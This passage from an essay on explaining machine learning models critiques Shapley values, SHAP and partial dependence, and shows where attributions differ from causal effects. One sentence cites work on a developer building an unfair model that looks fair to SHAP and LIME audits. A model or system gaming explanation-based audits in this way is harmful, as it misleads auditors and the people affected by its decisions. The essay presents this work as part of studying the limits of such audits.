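One drawback of the marginal rule is that it runs the model on people who do not exist. In the example, the entry for x₁ requires the output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, values that no member of the population has. Mase and colleagues list other combinations that can result from mixing different people's values: people who finished high school before they were born, residents of both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose lowest oxygen level is above their average. They think users can't trust an explanation that depends on predictions for such cases.

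The duplicate features show how serious this can be. Training data in which x₁ always equals x₂ can't determine what a model does at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the model outputs a and b at those two points, and 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1) as before, the marginal scores for a person at (1, 1) are (1 + a − b)/4 for x₁ and (1 + b − a)/4 for x₂.

| Model | a | b | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
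| Uses x₁ only | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Uses x₂ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Averages the two | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Erratic | 9 | 0 | 2½ | −2 |

All four models make identical predictions for everyone in the population. The conditional rule, which uses only inputs that occur in the population, gives both features ¼ in every row. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result for data spread along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ of a square and models that are constant on each cell of a grid, with an average output of zero. In this setting, one cannot infer anything from marginal Shapley values about the model's other predictions on the diagonal, because whatever those predictions are, one can always alter the model off the diagonal to produce the same scores.

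A dishonest developer can exploit this freedom. Mase and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who describe an algorithm that treats real people unfairly but appears fair under LIME and SHAP because of its outputs on synthetic cases.

Mase and colleagues prefer a method called cohort Shapley. Its v(S) is the average prediction among real people in the dataset who resemble the person on the features in S. The method needs only a list of predictions, so they could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, without having the algorithm. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, but they wanted to score it anyway because it may matter through its association with the inputs COMPAS does take. They acknowledge that crediting an unused variable is controversial. In the duplicate example, their method would give x₂ the same ¼ as the conditional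 rule.

Rozenfeld replies that conditioning is wrong in principle, whereas impossible inputs are a practical problem that comes from sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and analysts can often repair it at least partly. This is plausible for loosely correlated features but much less so for exact duplicates, because more data from the same population would never include the missing combination. The distinction between features and inputs provides a better defense of the marginal rule. A clerk can type x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 into the form, and the program will return an output. The scores 2½ and −2 correctly summarize how the erratic program responds to its inputs, even if nobody who applies it to real people will ever see that behavior.

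Chen and colleagues propose choosing between the rules according to the application, since neither is right in general. The marginal rule makes scores "true to the model", and the conditional rule makes them "true to the data". An auditor who wants to know whether a program reads a certain field needs the marginal rule, while a biologist looking for measurements that carry information about a disease may do better with the conditional one. This seems right, but it means that conditional scores can't be used to measure an input's effect on the output, because they can credit an input that has no effect.

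The compromise also leaves out a reading that many people have in mind, in which a feature can affect the output by influencing another feature. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, imagines a cancer model that uses smoking as its only input, in a world where a person's genes influence whether they smoke. Marginal filling-in gives the genes a score of zero. Basu considers this a correct answer to "Why did my model predict a person has lung cancer?" but not to the question of what caused the model to predict it. Basu's alternative is a value function that uses a causal graph.

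### Several meanings of zero importance

Part of the dispute is about what it means for a feature not to matter. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate the definitions that different methods rely on:

| Notion | A feature is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing its input never changes the model's output |
| Marginal statistical | it is independent of the outcome |
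| Conditional statistical | it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known |
| Risk-based | the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it |
| Causal | intervening on it does not change the distribution of the outcome |

Only functional irrelevance means that a feature has no input effect. The causal notion in the last row concerns the outcome in the world.

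A feature can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another. Suppose a model averages two identical features, ½x₁ + ½x₂. Each feature is conditionally irrelevant, because it adds no information once the other is known. Neither is functionally irrelevant, since changing x₁ from 0 to 2 while holding x₂ at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. A feature can also be marginally irrelevant without being conditionally irrelevant. If the outcome is 1 when two independent, fair coin flips differ and 0 otherwise, each flip on its own is independent of the outcome, but together they determine it.

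Risk-based irrelevance also depends on which models one allows. Raskutti and colleagues let the outcome equal x₁² and add a second feature that is also x₁². The second feature adds no information to x₁, but a linear model can't represent the curve without it. They prove that, under some technical conditions, functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the function determines the outcome exactly and no feature is redundant. Either noisy outcomes or duplicated measurements can make the two differ.

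Even under the marginal rule, a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect on the model's output either. A feature with no effect must score zero, but a feature can also score zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. This matters because practitioners commonly rank features by their average absolute score and typically discard those with small averages, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025).

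For example, suppose the model with duplicate features outputs 2 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), so that a = 2 and b = 1. Then the marginal score of x₂ is zero for everyone in the population, and so is its average absolute score. But it would be a mistake to report that the model doesn't respond to x₂, because changing x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₁ = 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₁ = 1. Dropping x₂ would still be harmless if the model were only used on real people, since x₁ alone reproduces every prediction for them.

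### An average over many changes

When a model has only one feature, there are no other features for it to correlate with, so the marginal and conditional rules agree and the Shapley value is f(x) − E[f(X)]. Even this score does not measure the effect of changing the feature. For example, if f(x) = x² and x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 1 and the score is x² − 1.

A person with x = 1 gets a score of zero, even though the function's slope there is 2 and moving from x = 1 to x = 2 raises the output from 1 to 4. The score is zero because it averages the effects of moving to 1 from everybody else's value. That move would raise the output for the 68% of people between −1 and 1 and lower it, often by more, for the other 32%, and these effects cancel exactly. The score's sign can also be misleading. At x = 0.5 the score is −0.75, although increasing x increases the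 output.

Two features can also get different scores when their effects on the output are equal. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2, and that 90% of people have x₁ = 2 but only 10% have x₂ = 2. Someone with a 2 for both gets a score of 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, although lowering either feature to 1 would reduce the output by exactly 1. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) described this kind of example as a failure to treat equal inputs equally. Janzing and colleagues don't think it is a problem, because a value farther from its average contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average prediction. That is sensible if the aim is to explain why a case is unusual, and they mention outliers as a use for such scores. But the scores in this example don't show how much the output would change if either feature were changed.

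The opposite error can also occur, where a feature has a nonzero score even though changing it would not change the model's output for that person. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1 and 0 otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 1 for either value of x₂. But x₂ has a Shapley value of −⅛, because when x₁ is still unknown, learning that x₂ = 0 lowers the average output from ¾ to ½.

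*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) treats such results as errors. It calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule for the prediction, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any value were removed. Here the only such rule is x₁ = 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The paper shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero scores while relevant ones score zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. One could defend −⅛ as an average over the orders in which features are added, but it is wrong as an estimate of what changing x₂ would do for this person.

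Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, make the general case that the game-theory problem Shapley solved does not match the purposes for which people use his solution. Shapley values have mathematical properties that people may not want in an explanation, and they do poorly against established accounts of what people expect from one. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. Additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, are a reasonable candidate for such a setting. A feature's marginal score in an additive model is its function's value minus that function's average, and anyone who can see the function can read off the effect of changing the feature.

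Rozenfeld disagrees with Kumar and colleagues about the remedy. They see building causal knowledge into Shapley values as an added complication, but Rozenfeld replies that leaving it out only replaces it with implicit assumptions.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of attribution formulas can't avoid examples like these. The result covers every method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The proof also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, using the scores to infer how a model behaves can be no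 better than random guessing.

The functions f(x) = x² and g(x) = 2 − x² both output 1 at x = 1, and both have an average output of 1 over the population. Any complete method that measures from this average must therefore give the feature a score of zero at x = 1 in both cases. But moving from x = 1 to x = 2 raises f by 3 and lowers g by 3, so someone who has only the prediction and the score can't tell which way the output will go. Adding more features doesn't help, because SHAP scores a sum of one-feature functions term by term, and the same construction works on each term.

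The theorem depends heavily on the richness assumption. If the model is known to be linear, a score of 3 for somebody 10 units above the average implies a weight of 0.3, which gives the effect of any change in the feature. In a rich class, a model can behave differently near that person and offset the difference elsewhere, leaving the score unchanged. The theorem establishes that inference *can* fail, but it doesn't show that inference usually fails for the networks people train. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. That is a little misleading, because SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the problem is that these properties guarantee so little.

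*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that this is more discouraging than a theorem about complicated functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. In the table of four models above, for example, the scores of x₁ and x₂ varied widely from row to row, but they always added up to ½.

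Günther and colleagues ask how much a recipient can learn from an explanation if they already know the type of model and its prediction for one case. They count an explanation as informative if, on a random sample of other cases, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the known prediction alone left possible. By this standard, marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but become informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth.

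The proof uses the fact that a person's marginal scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using tiny regions that avoid all such points, and still produce the required scores. For the same reason, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one. Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but they are informative when the gradient is bounded and can't change too fast.

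The closest case that would receive a different decision remains a valid explanation even for complex models. If it really is the closest, every case nearer to the person gets the same decision. The software people use in practice searches by heuristics, so it may miss a closer case that would receive a different decision.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what a recipient can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave weaker, probabilistic conclusions to future work, and they accept that attributions are useful heuristics for exploring data and finding bugs. In such work, an analyst can check a suspicion that an attribution raises. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, LIME attributions suggested that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". Anyone with the classifier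 could test this by deleting the word from the messages and counting how often its prediction changed.

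## Why importance to a predictive model is not an effect in the world

A feature can have a large score without driving the outcome, even when the attribution describes its model correctly and the model predicts well. When the model predicts badly, mistaking importance for causation is easy to catch. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, on 20 random features and a random target. With few training cases, the model fitted coincidences, and SHAP importance correctly identified the features it used. Permutation importance on new cases showed that none of them improved its predictions. But testing on new cases does not catch the errors in this section, which would remain even in a perfect predictor trained on unlimited data.

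### A simulated kidney disease model

Comparing attributions with real effects requires knowing the real effects, so Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated patients from a causal graph they designed. In this graph, smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease. Age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys.

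They trained XGBoost on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to detect kidney disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescriptions. Diabetes was not among the features. On 100,000 new cases the model had an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that a random patient with the disease got a higher risk score than a random patient without it 80% of the time. It was also well calibrated, so its predicted risks matched the actual frequencies. Carriero and colleagues then computed SHAP values:

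| Feature | Effect on kidney disease | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises the risk, through hypertension | Least important |
| Hypertension | Raises the risk | Much more important than smoking |
| Age | Raises the risk | Higher age lowers the prediction |
| Insulin | None | Most important |

Someone who read the scores as effects would be right about hypertension and wrong about the rest.

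Smoking ranks last because hypertension is a mediator. Suppose that smoking raises the chance of hypertension from 30% to 60%, and that hypertension raises the chance of kidney disease from 5% to 15%. Then 11% of smokers and 8% of nonsmokers get the disease, so smoking has an effect of 3 percentage points. But a model that includes hypertension as an input should predict 15% for everyone with hypertension and 5% for everyone else, whether they smoke or not, so its input effect for smoking is zero. Carriero and colleagues describe the information in the two features as largely interchangeable, but strictly, smoking cannot replace hypertension, which still improves the prediction a good deal once smoking is known.

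Age has the wrong sign because every training case came from a hospital. Hospitalization is a collider, a common effect of age and kidney disease, and sampling only hospital patients holds it fixed. This can reverse a relationship, as in a hypothetical town with 10,000 young and 10,000 old residents. The hospital admits half of the people with kidney disease, whatever their age. For unrelated reasons, it also admits 2% of the young people and 20% of the old people without the disease.

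| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with kidney disease | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Admitted with kidney disease | 250 | 500 |
| Admitted without it | 190 | 1,800 |
| Share of patients with kidney disease | 57% | 22% |

Old people are twice as likely as young people to have the disease in the town, but less than half as likely in the hospital, because old people are admitted for so many other reasons. Statisticians call this selection bias. A model that gives young patients a 57% risk is right about this hospital but would be badly wrong about young people in the town. Carriero and colleagues conclude from this that a score with an unexpected sign doesn't necessarily mean the model is faulty, so attributions are a poor way to check whether a model makes medical sense.

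Insulin ranks first because it is a proxy for diabetes, an unmeasured confounder. In this example, nearly all patients on insulin have diabetes, which damages the kidneys, so the prescription is valid evidence for predicting kidney disease. A doctor who stopped the insulin because they thought it caused kidney disease would not prevent any cases and would probably make the patients sicker.

Carriero and colleagues point out that recording diabetes would probably make insulin unimportant to the model, which would bring insulin's score closer to its true effect. Recording hypertension also made smoking unimportant, but this moved smoking's score away from its true effect. Adding a column to a hospital's records can change the scores without changing anything in the patients' bodies, and there may be no set of columns that makes every score right. Epidemiologists know a version of this problem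 as the Table 2 fallacy, a name Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland introduced in 2013. Medical papers often list all the coefficients of a regression in their second table, and readers take each one for an effect, although the assumptions behind a causal estimate typically hold for at most one of the variables. The problem occurs even in plain regression, so using a transparent model instead of XGBoost would not help.

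Carriero and colleagues built these mechanisms into their simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how often they occur in real medical data. It does show that they can be present even when a model has good discrimination and calibration. One can explain each discrepancy afterward because the simulation has only four features and a known graph. Carriero and colleagues expect this to be much harder with hundreds of features and an incomplete understanding of the disease.

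### Reverse causation and shared credit

None of the four features in the kidney model was an effect of the disease, but real medical records are full of such effects, including symptoms and test results. They are often the best predictors available. Molnar and colleagues generated data from a linear causal model in which every coefficient was 1 and every noise term had a variance of 1, and fitted a linear regression:

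ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅.

The regression explained 94.3% of the variance in Y and gave all five features nearly equal weight, although x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause Y.

Such weights arise, for instance, if x₁ and x₂ cause Y, Y causes x₄ and x₅, and x₃ also influences x₄. The regression then has three equally noisy estimates of Y, namely x₁ + x₂, x₅ and x₄ − x₃. The best prediction is their average, so every feature gets a weight of about one third, with a minus sign for x₃. In such a model, raising x₂ by one unit raises Y by one unit, three times as much as its weight suggests. The effects of Y have taken most of the credit, because they carry information about Y that the model would otherwise have had to get from its causes. (The real-world effect of x₂ on the *prediction* would be about right, since x₄ and x₅ would rise along with Y, and 0.323 + 0.342 + 0.334 is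 almost exactly 1.)

A model can also divide a cause's importance between the cause and features that are only correlated with it. Suppose that a stroke model gives blood pressure a weight of 2 and smoking a weight of 1.2, with both features on the same scale. The hospital then adds a second blood pressure reading that always equals the first. Any two weights that sum to 2 now produce the same predictions, so the data can't determine the split. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, would give each reading a weight of 1, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². Smoking would become the highest-ranked feature, though neither its effect nor that of blood pressure has changed. The lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, has the same penalty for 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, so the result could depend on details of the software. If the second column is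 instead a harmless trait that closely tracks blood pressure, half of the weight may go to a feature that has no effect on strokes.

Molnar and colleagues recommend interpreting strongly dependent features jointly. A joint score avoids dividing importance arbitrarily among the features, but it can't show which one is the cause, which someone planning a treatment needs to know.

### A big breakfast as evidence against diabetes

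A feature can get a large score even if it is unrelated to the outcome, as x₃ may be in the regression above. Such a feature is called a suppressor. Its score can be calculated exactly in Martin and Haufe's example of a patient who eats before a diabetes test. As before, measured glucose is G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U, and the carbohydrate C is independent of diabetes Y. Martin and Haufe fitted XGBoost models to this example, but a linear model is enough to show how C gets its score.

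Moving breakfast to the left-hand side of the equation gives

$$G - 0.4\,C = 85 + 40\,Y + U.$$

The left-hand side is the reading with the contribution of breakfast removed. It is uncorrelated with C, and so is Y, which means that a linear model has no further use for C once it has this corrected reading. Only one slope remains to be found. The variance of Y is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the slope is

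$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\; G - 0.4C)}{\mathrm{Var}(G - 0.4C)} = \frac{40 \times 0.1275}{40^2 \times 0.1275 + 10^2} = \frac{5.1}{304} \approx 0.0168.$$

The best linear predictor therefore gives glucose a weight of 0.0168 and breakfast a weight of −0.4 × 0.0168 ≈ −0.0067. Breakfast alone explains none of the variance in diabetes, while glucose alone explains 5.1²/(0.1275 × 404) ≈ 50%, where 404 is the variance of the raw reading. Together they explain 5.1²/(0.1275 × 304) ≈ 67%.

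For someone who ate 110 grams, 50 more than average, breakfast therefore gets a marginal Shapley value of −0.0067 × 50 ≈ −0.34. This is large compared with the average prediction of 0.15. Someone who reads it causally would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

The following three patients have no diabetes and no measurement noise, and differ only in what they ate. (The scores are rounded.)

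| Breakfast | Glucose | Score of glucose | Score of breakfast | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 85 | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0.05 |
| 60 g | 109 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 110 g | 129 | +0.23 | −0.34 | 0.05 |

Entering a larger breakfast in the form, with glucose unchanged, lowers the model's output by 0.0067 per gram. Actually eating more also raises glucose, which offsets that drop. Breakfast therefore has a sizable effect as a model input, even though eating more changes neither the prediction nor the risk of diabetes.

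With conditional filling-in, the third patient's breakfast score is closer to zero but still negative, at about −0.11. Adding breakfast first doesn't change the prediction, because people who eat 110 grams have the same average prediction as everyone else. Adding it after glucose lowers the prediction, because the breakfast explains the high reading. Martin and Haufe found the same negative pattern with XGBoost and three million simulated patients, so it doesn't come from using a linear model or too little data. They also give a formula for the exact probability of diabetes. For the two patients compared earlier, who both had a reading of 125, it gives 99.8% for the one who ate nothing and less than 0.01% for the one who ate 100 grams.

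Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure increases with age, so a good model has to judge a reading against the patient's age, which makes age a suppressor. For the same blood pressure, the model gives an older patient a lower risk, as if age were protective. In image classification, lighting or weather could be suppressors.

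A real cause can also act as a suppressor. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a higher body mass index (BMI) causes diabetes, raising the risk from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. BMI and diabetes both raise two measures of blood sugar, which the model receives as features. Among people with the same blood sugar, a high BMI partly accounts for the reading and makes diabetes a less likely explanation. High BMIs received negative Shapley values, the opposite of BMI's true effect.

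### From brain imaging to explanation benchmarks

Statisticians have studied suppressors since at least 1941, when Paul Horst discussed predictors that are independent of the outcome. Later writers have defined the term in partly contradictory ways. The importance of suppressors for explaining machine learning became clear in brain imaging, where researchers trained linear models to infer a mental state from many recording channels and used the weights to judge which channels were involved. In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, that a channel containing only noise can receive a large weight if the model uses it to cancel the same noise in another channel. They proposed looking instead at the covariance between each channel and the model's output, which they called the activation pattern. In the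 breakfast example, the effect of breakfast cancels out of the output, so the covariance is zero.

Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues proved in 2018 that three methods for explaining neural networks reduce to the weights when the model is linear. One uses gradients, and the other two are related methods that pass credit backward through the network layer by layer. Any method that reduces to the weights in this way has the same problem they do. Rick Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), with artificial data that deliberately included suppressors. Various explanation methods failed to identify the suppressors as unimportant.

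Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the simulations with formulas. They considered a target z that is −1 or 1 and two features,

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2,$$

where the noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only x₁ contains information about the target. The best classifier is linear, with weights

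$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where α is a positive constant that gives the weights a combined length of 1. If the noise terms have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the feature that contains only noise gets slightly more weight than the one that contains the signal. In other settings its weight can be more than twice as large. Ignoring low-ranked features is therefore no protection.

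Marginal SHAP gives the two features scores of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. LIME, integrated gradients, partial dependence and permutation importance also give x₂ some importance whenever c isn't zero. So do counterfactual explanations, because the shortest route to a different decision changes x₂ as well as x₁. Some measures give x₂ exactly zero, including the activation pattern and the average prediction among cases that share a value of x₂. A version of Shapley values that divides up the explained variance does too, but Martin and Haufe note that this holds only for that example and under a particular approximation.

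Later benchmarks extended the tests to nonlinear image problems, brain scans with artificial lesions, and text. In *Feature salience not task-informativeness drives machine learning model explanations* (2026), Benedict Clark and colleagues reported that image explanations favor visually prominent features, even when those features carry no information about the target or were absent during training. This problem is separate from suppression, but a user who sees a highlighted region cannot easily tell the two apart.

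*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that how much suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields, and it recommends simulations with realistic data for each application. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target, and it isn't clear what the correct score would be for one that is slightly related. The mathematics shows that the error can occur in very simple models, and if a method fails on those, there needs to be some other reason to trust it in harder cases.

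### Whether a suppressor should score zero

The critics have turned their objection into a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature nonzero importance only when the feature by itself is statistically associated with the outcome. Methods that score the breakfast at −0.34 don't have it. Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary for most of the purposes people have for explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, discovering new relationships and finding targets for treatment. Without it, a doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with a disease might reject an excellent model because age has a high score, or a scientist might spend years on a gene that only helps to cancel noise.

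They also question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. Consider a hiring test that measures ability but, because of a design flaw, scores women five points too low. A good model would add five points for women. Gender would then have a nonzero importance score, which an auditor might take as proof of discrimination. But the adjustment keeps gender from affecting the assessment, and removing it would make the model underrate women.

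There is also a good case for the nonzero score, because the model uses the breakfast field and its accuracy depends on it. Shuffling the breakfasts among patients multiplies the linear model's mean squared error by about 2.3. If a nurse leaves the field blank for the patient who ate 110 grams and the software enters zero, the prediction jumps from 0.05 to 0.79, and a healthy person appears to have diabetes. Anyone responsible for the form needs to know this, and a score of zero for breakfast would hide it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which features a model uses, for example to drop the others, but they object to researchers offering the same scores for every purpose.

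A single score can't satisfy both the statistical association property and a rule from Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients. Under their rule, if an input and its reference point differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score. Compare a patient who has a glucose reading of 115 and ate 110 grams at breakfast with a reference patient who has the same reading and ate 60. Their predictions differ by 0.34, so breakfast must get a nonzero score under this rule, but the statistical association property requires a score of zero. The rule is appropriate for claims about the model's inputs, and the property for claims about which features are informative about the outcome on their own.

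Common tests of explanation quality don't show whether a feature has an effect in the world, because they only check the explanation against the model. Many of them delete the highest-scoring features and check whether the model gets worse. Wilming and colleagues show that deleting a suppressor always makes the best model worse, so an explanation that highlights the suppressor passes. That is the correct result for an explanation of the model, but it isn't evidence about the disease.

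The statistical association property is too weak to support causal claims. Insulin is strongly associated with kidney disease in the simulation, so a method could have the property and still rank insulin first. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient. It is not even necessary for finding causes, because a cause can be unassociated with its effect when its influence depends on another variable.

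### Scoring features one at a time

The simplest way to get rid of suppressors is to measure how much knowing each feature alone changes the expected outcome, E[Y | X_j] − E[Y]. For breakfast this is zero, as it should be. In 2025, Clark and colleagues and Anders Gjølbye and colleagues developed related remedies for more complex models. Martin and Haufe object that features can work in combination. In their example, two independent features each equal 0 or 1 with probability one half, and the outcome is Y = X₁ × X₂. They state that both features have zero importance when considered alone.

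This is a mistake. The average of Y is ¼, since both features must be 1 for Y to be 1. Among cases with X₁ = 1 the average is ½, and among cases with X₁ = 0 it is 0. The importance of X₁ alone is therefore +¼ or −¼:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | Importance of X₁ alone | Importance of X₁ once X₂ is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +¼ | +½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −¼ | −½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | 0 |

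Their statement is true if the features take the values −1 and 1 instead. Y then depends only on whether the two features differ, as in the earlier example of two coin flips, so neither has any importance alone.

The objection still holds after the correction, because even with values of 0 and 1 the single-feature scores leave out part of what happens. In the first row of the table, Y is ¾ above its average, but the two features' scores add up to only ½. In the second row, X₁ gets a score of +¼ although changing it would make no difference while X₂ is 0. With values of −1 and 1, the single-feature scores would miss both causes of the outcome.

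Scoring features one at a time also leaves most of the kidney model's errors in place. Smoking would regain some importance, because hypertension would no longer make it redundant. But insulin would keep its high score, since its association through diabetes exists whether or not the analyst considers other features. Age would keep the wrong sign, because the selection happened before the scoring. A symptom would still look like a cause of the disease that produces it. Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley, which keeps the other features in the calculation and uses a causal graph to avoid the false associations that colliders create.

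## What it would take for an attribution to equal a causal effect

An input's effect on a model's prediction sometimes matches its effect on the real-world outcome, but this depends on conditions about the world as well as the model. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) bases these conditions on the observation that Friedman's partial dependence formula is the same as the backdoor adjustment formula, which comes from a separate field.

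### Partial dependence as backdoor adjustment

With C standing for the other features, the partial dependence of a model f on feature j is

$$PD_j(x) = \sum_c f(x, c)\; P(X_C = c).$$

Suppose the model has learned the true average outcome for every combination of inputs, so that f(x, c) = E[Y | X_j = x, X_C = c]. Substituting this gives

$$PD_j(x) = \sum_c \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j = x, X_C = c]\; P(X_C = c).$$

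The right-hand side is the backdoor formula, with the other inputs as Z. If those inputs are a valid adjustment set for feature j, the sum equals E[Y | do(X_j = x)], and the difference between two points on the curve is both the average input effect and the real-world effect on the outcome.

In the earlier example of two treatments, a model that predicts recovery from treatment and severity would learn the four percentages in the table. Its partial dependence is 0.70 for the expensive treatment and 0.60 for the cheap one, which are the correct answers. A model that predicts recovery from treatment alone gives 0.58 and 0.72.

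The result carries over to SHAP most easily when the model is linear. The marginal Shapley value β_j(x_j − E[X_j]) is then the effect of moving the feature from its average to this person's value. When features interact, marginal Shapley values are computed from differences between the partial dependence functions of groups of features, so the features outside each group must be a valid adjustment set for that group. They can meet the backdoor criterion for every group only if no feature causes another, which is rare in medical or financial records.

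Zhao and Hastie tried the method on 39,797 news articles, using 58 features to predict how often people shared each one. They treated all the features other than the title as possible confounders, because editors usually choose a title near the end of the publication process. Articles with emotionally extreme titles got up to 30% more shares, but the partial dependence curve put the effect of the title at 10% or less. The data alone could not justify this causal reading, which relies on knowing the order in which editors make decisions.

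None of these conditions is necessary for a claim about the model's own output. Zhao (2024) notes in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…”* that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds automatically for such a claim, because the inputs alone determine the output.

### How each condition can fail

An unmeasured confounder leaves a backdoor path open, as severity does in the model that predicts recovery from treatment alone. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, point out that nobody can rule out such confounders with observational data alone. Zhao and Hastie faced this problem with data on 506 areas of Boston. Partial dependence curves suggested that air pollution doesn't affect house prices until it reaches a certain level, where prices drop sharply. They had about 12 other features of each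 area to adjust for, including crime and distance to the city center, but still could not tell whether pollution or something they had not measured caused the drop.

Mediators among the inputs cause a different error. Houses farther from Boston's employment centers cost more on average. Zhao and Hastie assume that nothing else in the data determines where an area lies, so they take this association as the total effect of distance. But with crime and the other features held fixed, the model's predicted price falls with distance. People seem willing to pay more to live near work, but the drawbacks of areas near the center outweigh this. Partial dependence on distance gives only the direct effect, which has the opposite sign from the total effect. *Causal dependence plots* proves that partial dependence always shows a "natural direct effect" on the model's output, meaning the effect of changing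 one variable while the others keep the values they had before the change.

Leaving mediators out isn't always better. Zhao and Hastie describe a 2015 model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the better care kept more of them alive. A doctor who used the model to send low-risk patients home would remove the care that made their risk low.

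Colliders are a problem because the same variable can be both a collider and a confounder. In one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs, X₄ influences both X₁ and Y, so an analyst who wants the effect of X₁ has to control for it. But X₄ is also a collider on the path X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y, and controlling for it opens that path. The analyst therefore has to control for X₃ or X₅ as well, and if neither is in the data, the estimate is biased whether or not X₄ is included.

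The backdoor formula also needs overlap, which means that each value of the feature has to occur at every level of the other inputs. Suppose doctors had given the expensive treatment to all 500 severely ill patients. The model's prediction for severely ill patients on the cheap treatment would then be extrapolated from other patients. A prediction of 40% would give the correct average of 60% for the cheap treatment, which makes the expensive one 10 points better. But the model might instead predict 80%, the recovery rate of mildly ill patients on the cheap treatment. The average would then be 80%, and the expensive treatment would look 10 points worse. Testing the model on more patients treated by the same doctors wouldn't reveal the mistake, because no severely ill patient would have received the cheap treatment.

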